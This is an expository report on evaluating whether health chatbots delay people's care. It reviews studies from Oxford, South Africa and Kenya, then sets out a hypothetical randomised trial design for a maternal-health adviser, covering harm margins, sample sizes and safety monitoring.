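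The researchers randomised participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

Participants who used the models identified relevant conditions much less often than the models did alone. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, and the participants named one in fewer than 35% of their answers.

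Some of the loss came from people leaving out necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later. The models also made it hard to pick out the right answer. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

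Two participants with the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o after describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One was told it was an emergency, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned an important detail, that the headache came on suddenly. The other answer was still dangerous, because the symptoms were alarming even without that detail. A grader who saw only answers to well-written case descriptions would never have seen it.

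Control participants, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), and were also better at naming serious conditions. But no model's users differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action, which about 43% of all answers gave.

That null result doesn't rule out harm. With 600 answers in each group, the comparison between one model and the control group has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, and slightly more because most people answered twice. A chatbot that led five in every hundred people to the wrong choice could easily have gone undetected. Wrong choices also include both staying at home with a brain haemorrhage and calling an ambulance for a cold. Bean and colleagues examined the direction of errors and found that all four groups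 tended to underestimate urgency, with no significant evidence that the chatbots made this better or worse.

The gap between models and users could also protect people, because a participant who overlooks a correct suggestion may overlook a dangerous one too. The number of bad answers can therefore overstate harm as well as understate it, and researchers can find out which only by comparing what people do.

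Simulated patients did not behave like the real participants. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, and it chose the right course of action 57% of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong, whereas real people varied. Their scores only weakly predicted how well real users would do in a given scenario. Simulated patients are an inexpensive way to find faults in an adviser, but they can't replace people in a test of harm.

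All three models have long been superseded, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest. Incomplete messages may remain a problem for longer, though newer models could reduce it by asking for the missing information. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free answers included at least one direct question to the patient. Researchers could use the Oxford method again, with current models, to test whether people answer such questions well.

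The study can't test behaviour, because participants were paid £2.25 each to judge somebody else's symptoms. They only had to choose "accident and emergency" on a screen, whereas a mother may have to find money for a motorcycle taxi at midnight and persuade her husband that the trip is necessary. None of the ten conditions was specific to pregnancy or newborns. The control group had the National Health Service's website, which is a demanding comparison, and the same chatbot might be an improvement for a woman whose alternative is a neighbour's opinion.

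### Whether people follow personal advice

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied advice about people's own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises their 2025 trial, in which participants talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters including health, careers and relationships. This is evidence that people act on a chatbot's advice after the conversation ends, which a study with invented patients cannot provide.

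People who report following advice have not necessarily changed their behaviour. Someone who already planned to see a doctor will truthfully say that she followed the chatbot's advice to see one. People may also follow easy advice, such as going to bed earlier, far more often than advice that costs money or frightens them.

*Tailored to you* also describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that was poorly justified. If the same holds for health advice, wrong answers are most dangerous when they come with convincing reasons. Graders should then record how persuasive a wrong answer is as well as how wrong it is.

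### Planned and actual care-seeking in South Africa

MomConnect is the South African health department's messaging service for pregnant women and mothers. In May and June 2023, researchers invited its users to try a WhatsApp symptom checker made by the German company Ada Health. *Can Mobile Health Tools Increase Safe Health-Seeking Behaviour?* describes how each woman first said whether she intended to seek care, then used the symptom checker, and a week later answered a survey about what she had done.

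A symptom checker works through an assessment of the user's symptoms and ends with a level of urgency and suggested next steps. This leaves less room than a free-form adviser does for unexpected answers, or for a user to change the answer by arguing. Of the 968 participants, 94% were assessing their own symptoms, so the study provides little evidence about how parents decide whether a newborn needs care.

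When the study appeared in *Nature Health* in June 2026, the company announced it in a press release headlined *More Than Half of Pregnant Women and Mothers Who Received Treatment* (2026). The company reported that over half of the users who got treatment had started out with no plan to seek care, and presented this as evidence that the tool improved women's decisions. But because the figure counts only women who received treatment, it leaves out any whom the tool wrongly reassured and who stayed at home.

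Preliminary figures in Ada Health's *Ada launches new collaboration to provide medical advice and care guidance* (2023) cover more of the women. In these figures, 45% changed their behaviour after using the tool, and 26% sought care when they had not intended to. If the second group is part of the first, another 19% changed in some other way. Some of that 19% had presumably planned to seek care and then did not. They matter most in a study of harm, although many may have been right to stay at home.

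The study had no randomised control group, and its trial registry entry, Ada Health's *Evaluating the Impact of a Symptom Checker on Healthcare-seeking Decisions*, classes it as observational. People often depart from their plans even without advice, because a headache clears up or a fever gets worse. Asking a woman about her plans may also prompt her to act. The invented figures below show how much this could matter. They assume that half of the women in each group of 1,000 with symptoms had planned to seek care.

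| What women did within a week | With a symptom checker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Had planned to seek care, and did | 350 | 380 |
| Had planned to seek care, but did not | 150 | 120 |
| Had not planned to seek care, but did | 250 | 200 |
| Had not planned to seek care, and did not | 250 | 300 |

With the symptom checker, 400 women departed from their plans, compared with 320 without it. Of the women who sought care, 42% of those with the checker had not planned to, compared with 34% of those without it. A study that measured only what women did with the checker would attribute every change of plan to the tool.

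The same table shows why it is useful to ask women whether they plan to seek care. With the checker, 600 women sought care, compared with 580 without it, so a trial that counted only visits would find a slight increase. Comparing visits with plans shows that, with the checker, 50 more women went to a clinic when they had not planned to, and 30 more stayed at home when they had planned to go. Because women state their plans before they get any advice, researchers in a randomised trial could compare how many of those who had planned to go stayed at home in the groups with and without an adviser.

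They would still need to know how many of the extra 30 were ill enough to need care. The South African study had a promising method for this. A panel of physicians reviewed the cases of 184 women and judged which level of urgency would have been safe and which most appropriate. Combining those judgements with the women's plans and actions would identify anyone who needed care, had meant to get it and stayed at home. But the 184 cases would probably include only a handful of such women, and without a control group nobody could tell whether the tool had changed their minds.

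Before using the tool, 167 of the 968 women said they did not know what they would do. An undecided woman who then went to a clinic did not reverse a plan, so counting her among those who "had not planned" to go would overstate the tool's influence.

The study has data on what women did only for those who answered a week later, so the worst outcomes may be missing, as in the messaging trials. The sample was also selective from the start, because women needed WhatsApp and enough English to complete an assessment.

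Ada Health is the lead sponsor of the study of its own product. Such sponsorship is common and does not make the findings false, but it is a reason to look for independent confirmation. The results also describe the product as it was in 2023, three years before they appeared in the journal. They are good evidence that women will use such a tool and report on it afterwards, but they can't show that it improved women's decisions or that it made no one's decisions worse.

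### The Kenyan trial of AI help for clinicians

The study that came closest to measuring damage to health is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. It took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, see most of the patients there. The trial randomised 103 of these officers to work with or without a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool read an officer's notes during a consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with suggestions about diagnosis and treatment.

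The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after three days and after 14, without knowing which of them had been treated with the tool's help. A panel of physicians then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed. Failures included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death.

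Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The unadjusted odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). In the main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the estimated odds were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The paper does not explain this reversal, but the spread of patients across the clinics suggests a reason. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance can reverse the overall comparison, as in this invented example.

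| Invented clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but looks worse overall because most of its patients were at the clinic where failure was common. Differences between officers could have the same effect if a few busy officers with many failures happened to be in one group. Randomisation evens out such differences on average, but with only 103 officers in 16 clinics, large imbalances can still arise by chance.

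In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations. The adjusted result better reflects the tool's effect because it mostly compares patients in similar circumstances.

The upper limit of 1.08 would raise a failure rate of 2.0% to about 2.2%, or one to two additional failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues calculated a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. Taken at face value, this excludes all but a very small average increase in treatment failure, which is much stronger evidence against harm than most of the messaging trials produced.

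This reassuring result depends heavily on the adjustment, though. A rough interval for the raw odds ratio, ignoring the grouping of patients by officer, runs from 0.8 to 1.4, which would not rule out a 40% increase in the odds of failure. Follow-up was also slightly uneven, as the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. Both numbers are small compared with 9,691 patients, but the difference of 32 is a third of the number of failures in either group.

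The upper limit applies to all treatment failures, most of which may not be serious. Only 31 patients in the analysis died or were hospitalized, 14 in the group with the tool and 17 in the other group. The odds ratio for these events is again 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have nearly doubled their odds. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

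In the paper's discussion, the researchers warn that finding no difference does not prove equal safety, since they had set no harm margin beforehand. This is a better summary than the abstract's statement that the tool "was safe".

### What changes without the clinician

The panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 consultations in which the tool had displayed a red signal, and judged both the tool's advice and the officer's response. They rated 42 pieces of advice (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 consultations, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Unsafe advice could therefore affect a patient only if an officer with medical training acted on it.

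The officers did not filter the advice very well. The panel judged 716 of their 1,000 decisions to follow or not follow it unjustified. It had rated 918 pieces of advice as safe or mostly safe, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice in that group. The officers' caution weakened whatever effect the tool had, whether helpful or harmful. The review also left out consultations in which the signal stayed green, so it can't be used to estimate how often the tool missed a serious mistake.

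Suppose a model gives advice that would cause treatment to fail in 1% of cases, and clinicians catch nine in ten of these errors. That would leave one extra failure per 1,000 patients, an increase the Kenyan trial could not rule out. If patients got the same advice directly and followed all of it, there would be ten extra failures per 1,000. Patients would not follow all of it, but no trial of clinicians can show how much patients would follow.

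The officers also questioned and examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and wrote them down in medical terms. Participants in the Oxford study did this part badly, and a mother at home would have to do it herself. The tool's good results with well-written notes do not show that it would do well with messages that leave out half the symptoms.

The trial's main limitation is that every patient had already come to a clinic, so it could not show whether advice persuades people to stay at home. It also excluded routine antenatal visits and people who needed emergency treatment on arrival, and only 5% of the patients were under a year old. Its results therefore provide almost no evidence about delayed care for newborns. Its follow-up methods would suit a trial of direct advice very well, particularly the two phone calls and the use of physicians who did not know which group a patient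 was in.

GPT-4o was already an old model by the time the trial appeared in June 2026. Studies of people generally have this problem because they take so long to publish. The Kenyan trial took 11 months from its last enrolment to publication, the Oxford study more than a year and the South African one three years. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their grades of ChatGPT Health's answers about six weeks after collecting them. Studies that only grade answers can keep up with new models, but they measure the step furthest from harm.

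The trial comparing two versions of MATRI was large and quick, and it randomised individual mothers. Its published results give the number of messages women sent, but not whether anyone waited too long to take a sick baby to a clinic.

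## How to design a trial that could detect behavioural harm

The trial in this section is hypothetical. A health service wants to offer pregnant women a conversational adviser built on a language model, and researchers want to know whether it makes mothers slower to seek care. Women join at about 28 weeks of pregnancy and stay in the trial until their baby is six weeks old. When a woman registers her phone number, software randomly assigns her to the adviser group or the control group.

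### Choosing the comparison

The simplest control group gets usual care without the adviser. This comparison would show what happens when a health service adds the adviser, which a ministry needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it. But the adviser also provides regular contact and reminders about danger signs. If these make some mothers quicker to go to a clinic and wrong answers make others slower, the two effects could cancel out.

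Researchers can reduce this problem by sending both groups the same scheduled messages and giving only one group the adviser. Any difference then comes from the conversations. India would be a fairly natural place for such a trial because ARMMAN set out to build a chatbot within Kilkari, a service that has reached more than 75 million women and children. Kilkari subscribers without the chatbot could be the control group.

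Comparing the software with a nurse line would show whether it does worse than a trained person, which matters if a service plans to replace its nurses. But nurses are expensive. Mobile WACh NEO had 12 for about 2,500 women, and at that ratio a group of 6,900 women taking part at once would need 33. For many services, nurses are also not a realistic alternative, and an adviser that does worse than a nurse could still be better than no reply. PROMPTS, for example, was getting about 12,000 questions a day by February 2025, according to IDRC, a Canadian research funder, and staff alone could not have answered them.

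In the illustrative trial, every woman gets the same fixed texts, which include a list of danger signs, and half the women also get the adviser. However, the texts may protect women from the adviser's mistakes. A mother who has just read that a baby who won't feed needs care is less likely to believe the adviser if it contradicts this, so the result might not apply to women who use the adviser without the texts.

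### When the control group already uses chatbots

Researchers can't stop women in the control group from asking ChatGPT for advice. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of American adults said they used chatbots for health reasons, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use during pregnancy seems to vary widely. In *Associations between pregnant women's attitudes toward, and literacy in, artificial intelligence*, 54% of the women surveyed had used AI while pregnant, but *Can ChatGPT be trusted?* found that only 8% of 300 pregnant Arabic-speaking women had used ChatGPT for dental information. These two surveys measured different kinds of use, so planners need a figure for chatbot use among their own participants.

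Suppose 40% of the control group use a public chatbot that delays care as often as the trial's adviser does, and 90% of the adviser group use either the chatbot or the adviser. The trial will then detect only about half of the harm that chatbots cause their users. If use were equal in both groups, the trial would find no difference between them, even if the advice were very dangerous.

Interviewers therefore have to ask women in both groups which chatbots they used and how often. Under the current checklist for reporting randomised trials, in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), researchers should describe any other care that each group received during the trial, which here should include other chatbots.

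An encouragement design is better for studying a public chatbot itself. Researchers randomly choose which clinics demonstrate the chatbot. The design works best where few women already use the chatbot and a demonstration would persuade many to start, because a small difference in use between the two groups of clinics would dilute any measured effect.

Randomising access gives a clearer answer when an operator controls who can log in, but planners still have to watch for control participants gaining access. In the Kenyan trial of AI help for clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 45 violations after a configuration error gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

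### Measuring delayed care

The main harm outcome is delayed care after a danger sign. In this trial, care counts as delayed if a mother takes more than 12 hours after noticing the sign to contact a health worker or set out for a facility, or if she does neither.

Interviewers phone every woman at 36 weeks of pregnancy and again one, three and six weeks after the birth. They ask both groups the same closed questions about things a mother can see, such as whether the baby refused to feed, breathed fast or had a fit. They avoid the term "danger sign", because an adviser can change what a mother considers dangerous. If a mother answers yes, they ask when the symptom started, what she did and when she left home.

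The timing of the calls affects which harms a trial can detect. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that looked for a blood disorder caused by the drug heparin in the first five days after surgery. The disorder appears 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, so the trial would have missed most cases. With newborns, the bigger danger is calling too late, because a mother may not remember at six weeks how many hours she waited in the first week.

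Interviewers should not know which group a woman is in. In the Bangladesh trial, Reiss and colleagues kept this from them at the start of each interview, but a participant can reveal it by mentioning the service. In the illustrative trial, interviewers therefore ask about chatbots last, after the questions about symptoms, delay and violence.

When a woman reports a symptom, staff look for her visit in the facility's register and note when she arrived and what the clinician found. They do the same for a random sample of women who reported no symptoms, to find visits they forgot or did not mention. Two doctors then read a summary that does not show the woman's group, and each judges whether she or her baby needed care that day. A third doctor settles disagreements, as in Agweyu and colleagues' classification of treatment failures. The adviser's log might show more exactly when a mother started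 to worry, but researchers should not use it to calculate delay because the control group has no such log.

The trial counts three other harms separately, since a combined index could hide one of them:

- **Needless visits:** trips after which the doctors judge that the woman or baby had not needed care, per 1,000 women randomised.
- **Harmful home treatment:** each substance a family gave the baby or put on the umbilical cord, with a separate question for each.
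- **Partner violence:** the closed question from Bangladesh, asked on each call while women are still using the adviser, after the interviewer has checked that the woman can talk privately.

Eligibility rules can hide harm too. The Kenyan trial CHV-NEO accepted women who shared a phone or needed someone at home to help them read and answer texts, according to Ronen and colleagues. A trial that excluded these women would be unlikely to detect what happens when a husband reads the conversation. A woman who fears her family's reaction should still be free to decline, but staff should record her reason. Reiss and colleagues screened 1,919 women, of whom 947 refused or were ineligible, but they had no figures on how many gave each reason.

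The trial also needs a plan for mothers whose babies die. In CHV-NEO, these mothers stop getting texts about the baby and instead get condolence messages for four weeks. The illustrative trial would do the same. It would also ask these mothers for an interview later, because leaving them out would remove the worst outcomes from the data.

### Setting a harm margin

Most trials test whether two groups differ, but a trial with a harm margin tests whether the data rule out a worsening as large as a preset margin. Suppose 30% of women in the control group who notice a danger sign delay care, and the planners set a margin of five percentage points. The adviser passes only if the upper confidence limit for the increase in the share who delay is below five points.

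The number of women with a danger sign needed in each group, *n*, is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Here *p* is the share of control women who delay and *m* is the margin. The 1.645 is for a one-sided 5% test for worsening, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing if the adviser makes no difference. With *p* = 0.30 and *m* = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,040 women per group. If 15% of participants notice a danger sign, the trial has to enrol about 6,900 women per group, or 7,700 to allow for losing a tenth of them.

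The last column of the table keeps the same margin for users but covers a trial in which assignment changes chatbot use by only 50 percentage points.

| Harm margin | Extra delays per 10,000 women at the margin | Women with a danger sign, per group | Women enrolled, per group | Enrolled if use differs by 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 260 | 1,700 | 6,900 |
| 5 points | 75 | 1,040 | 6,900 | 28,000 |
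| 3 points | 45 | 2,900 | 19,000 | 77,000 |
| 2 points | 30 | 6,500 | 43,000 | 173,000 |

The formula can't determine the right margin. If one in 50 extra delays were fatal, a five-point increase would cause 1.5 deaths per 10,000 women. Among the 3 million mothers registered with PROMPTS in early 2025, that would be 450 deaths. Before the trial, the planners should work through such figures with clinicians and mothers, and explain what benefit would justify the risk.

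A harmful adviser can still pass the test. With 1,040 women per group, the upper limit is about 3.3 points above the measured difference, so the adviser passes if the measured increase is below about 1.7 points. An adviser that really added two points would pass more than 40% of the time, while one that added five points would pass only about 5% of the time.

Partial use is especially dangerous in a trial with a harm margin because it makes it easier for a harmful adviser to pass. In a trial meant to prove a benefit, researchers have a strong reason to get people to use the service, because low use hides the benefit. If assignment changes use by 50 percentage points, the planners of a harm trial have to halve a five-point margin between the groups, which quadruples the required sample size. If they didn't, an adviser that delayed care for nearly ten in every hundred users with a danger sign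 could pass.

The calculation also assumes that women report their symptoms equally well in both groups. The adviser could change which symptoms women mention, so researchers can compare how often each group reports them and repeat the analysis with every woman randomised as the denominator. Delays would then affect 4.5% of the control group, and the margin would shrink to 0.75 percentage points. The trial would need about 9,400 women per group to have an 80% chance of passing this version of the test. That sample size is reasonable because the adviser can't distort this comparison as easily.

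Enrolling 6,900 participants per group would also help detect the other harms. If 6.5% of the control group reported physical violence by a partner, as in Bangladesh, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to about 7.7%. The Bangladesh trial could reliably detect only a doubling.

### Recording the version and grading conversations

Ideally the operator freezes the adviser's version for the whole trial. Agweyu and colleagues named the release of GPT-4o they used (May 2025), gave its settings and kept the instructions under version control. In *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) asks researchers to report the model's name, version and release date, the exact prompts, and the dates they used the model. The guideline is for studies that grade a chatbot's answers, not for randomised trials, so its developers advise trial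 researchers to use it with the CONSORT checklist.

Keeping a chatbot unchanged throughout a trial is often impractical. *A Bilingual AI-Based Chatbot for Nutrition Education* describes a trial with high-risk pregnant women in which the team read the chatbot's logs every week and refined its instructions during the study. This was sensible care for the participants, but it meant that women who joined late used a different chatbot from those who joined early.

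If the adviser has to change, the software should label every reply with the version that produced it, and staff should ask the adviser the same test questions before and after each change. Because both groups enrol at the same time, researchers can compare each version's users with women in the control group from the same months. However, if three versions each run for a third of the trial, the confidence interval for each version's effect will be about 1.7 times as wide as the one for the whole trial.

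Experts also grade a sample of the conversations, including some in which the software noticed no danger sign. They should not know what happened to the mother or baby, since a reply looks worse to someone who knows that the baby died. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* is a useful model. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. They found that 67 of those recommendations also appeared in the clinicians' final notes. A trial of direct advice would use the interviews instead of notes to find out what mothers did after a bad answer.

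If delays are equally common in both groups, the grades help show whether the advice was good or whether it was often bad and mothers ignored it. In the second case, a more persuasive version with the same faults could do harm.

### When staff see a dangerous answer

Suppose a nurse checking recent conversations sees that the adviser told a mother with heavy bleeding to rest until morning. The nurse has to phone her at once, which changes the intervention being tested, because users outside the trial would not get that call.

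The researchers should keep the woman in her original group and record the correction. Excluding her and others like her would remove the people whom the adviser had put in danger. The researchers can then estimate how much harm the corrections might have hidden. For example, staff might phone 40 of the 1,040 women in the adviser group who had a danger sign, and all 40 might then seek care promptly. If all 40 would otherwise have delayed, the share of women delaying would have been 3.8 percentage points higher with the adviser alone than the trial measured. A trial with that many corrections could support using the adviser only where nurses monitor it just as closely.

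Investigators should decide beforehand how much monitoring the real service will have and test the adviser with that amount. If the ethics committee requires more monitoring, the trial report should say so. Leaving the logs unread until the trial ends would be the wrong way to avoid the problem. Interviewers will also sometimes phone a mother while her baby is ill, and they should send her to a clinic whichever group she is in. Because of these calls, women in both groups will probably have fewer delays than they would have had without the trial.

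### The safety board

An independent safety board checks the results by group during the trial. Agweyu and colleagues' board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients, and the team reported every death and hospitalisation to the board within 48 hours of learning of it.

In the illustrative trial, an early review after 1,000 women would include only about 75 women with a danger sign in each group. The share of these women with delays would have to differ between groups by about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance. The early review would therefore be useful mainly for reading individual cases and finding unexpected faults.

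Halfway through, with about 520 such women in each group, a numerical rule becomes useful. The board might recommend a pause if delays are at least six percentage points more common in the adviser group. A harmless adviser would trigger this rule about one time in 60. An adviser that added ten points would trigger it about nine times in ten, but one that added five points would do so only about one time in three. The rule would protect participants from severe harm, but detecting moderate harm would usually require completing the trial. The threshold for stopping early because of a benefit should be stricter, since a mistaken claim of benefit could affect millions of users, whereas a mistaken pause would delay the trial by some weeks.

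The board should compare the number of deaths in each group as well as judging whether the adviser caused each one. Junqueira and colleagues warn that judgements about what caused a single event can be unreliable, and can be biased if the assessors know which treatment the person received. A doctor may reasonably attribute every newborn death to infection, even if delayed care made infections deadlier in one group.

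### Reporting the harms

Measuring harm well is of little use if the results are not published. Junqueira and colleagues cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. Their guidance adds items on harm to the CONSORT checklist, and Hopewell and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using this guidance alongside the 2025 version of the checklist.

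The guidance concerns reporting, but researchers can follow it only if they plan for it. They have to define each harm beforehand and record whether they asked every participant about it or waited for people to mention it. They should give the number of events in each group, even when it is zero, with both the absolute and the relative difference, and should not leave out harms that affected fewer than, say, 5% of participants. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against calling a treatment "safe", because the word can suggest that the treatment has no harms.

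Studies of chatbots often fall short of this standard. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of chatbots for depression and anxiety, found no reports of serious adverse events that researchers attributed directly to a chatbot. But it found that the studies reported adverse events inconsistently and often gave no information about them.

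### Objections to running such a trial

The most obvious objection is cost, since following 13,800 women with four calls each means about 55,000 interviews. The software costs little by comparison. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the language model cost about four US cents per patient. The researchers can save money by keeping most calls to a few questions and doing the full interview only with women who report a symptom and with a random sample of the others. Recruitment on this scale is possible, since MATRI's operator has already randomised about 30,000 women between two versions of its chatbot. Phoning women to ask what they did would be the main added expense, which seems modest for a service with millions of users.

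A stronger objection is that the model will be out of date before the results appear. Agweyu and colleagues accept this and call their own results a "temporal benchmark". But most of their delay came after the trial had finished enrolling patients, so part of it is avoidable.

Some findings should also remain useful after the model is replaced. If mothers in the trial followed a third of the dangerous answers, researchers could estimate a newer version's harm by combining that figure with expert grades of its answers. The estimate would be wrong if the newer version were more persuasive or made different mistakes, so the operator would still need to randomise users between versions to compare them.

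The trial is meant to find out whether the adviser helps, so the control group is not being denied a tool known to be useful. Some will still object that withholding it is unethical, since some users have trouble getting care. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), one in five Americans who used AI for health gave the cost of care or difficulty getting it as a major reason. A woman in the control group with no nurse to ask could have nobody to answer her. However, the control group keeps its usual care and the scheduled texts, and can get the adviser when follow-up ends. If the operator can't serve everyone at once anyway, choosing the first users at random is at least as fair as most other methods.

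The opposite worry is that the adviser may harm women in the trial. Researchers can't ethically give women an adviser they believe to be harmful in order to measure the damage, so they should fix every known danger first and test only a version they would be willing to offer.

### Case reports and surveillance after release

Some harms will be too rare or unexpected for any trial to detect. A case report describes what happened to one patient, usually written by the doctor who treated them. Surveillance after release collects such reports continuously, as drug regulators do for medicines. Junqueira and colleagues note that reports people volunteer can usefully supplement systematic questions, especially as signals of unexpected events.

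Case reports can reveal harms that a trial's planners did not anticipate. For example, three clinics might each admit a newborn poisoned by the same herbal remedy, which no planner had listed as a harmful home treatment, and each mother might show the doctor a chatbot conversation recommending it. Those three reports would be enough to make the operator search its logs and block the advice that day. Case reports can also cover new versions of the chatbot and people whom the trial excluded, and a saved conversation shows exactly what the user read.

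Doctors' reports of harm from a home remedy can't show how common the harm is. Suppose a service like PROMPTS receives 30 such reports in a year. That is one report per 100,000 mothers if 3 million are registered, but one per 1,000 if only 30,000 are. The number of users who asked about home remedies would be a better denominator, but only the operator can count them. The number of cases is also uncertain. If doctors report one case in 20, the true number is 600, and a news story about the remedy could double the number of reports without any change in the harm.

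Showing that the chatbot caused a common outcome such as delayed care requires a control group, even with a complete count of cases and users. Delays are also unlikely to be reported, because a clinician who sees a gravely ill baby may never learn that the mother asked a chatbot the night before. Clinics could identify more of these cases by asking every mother of a sick newborn where she had sought advice before coming, and when.
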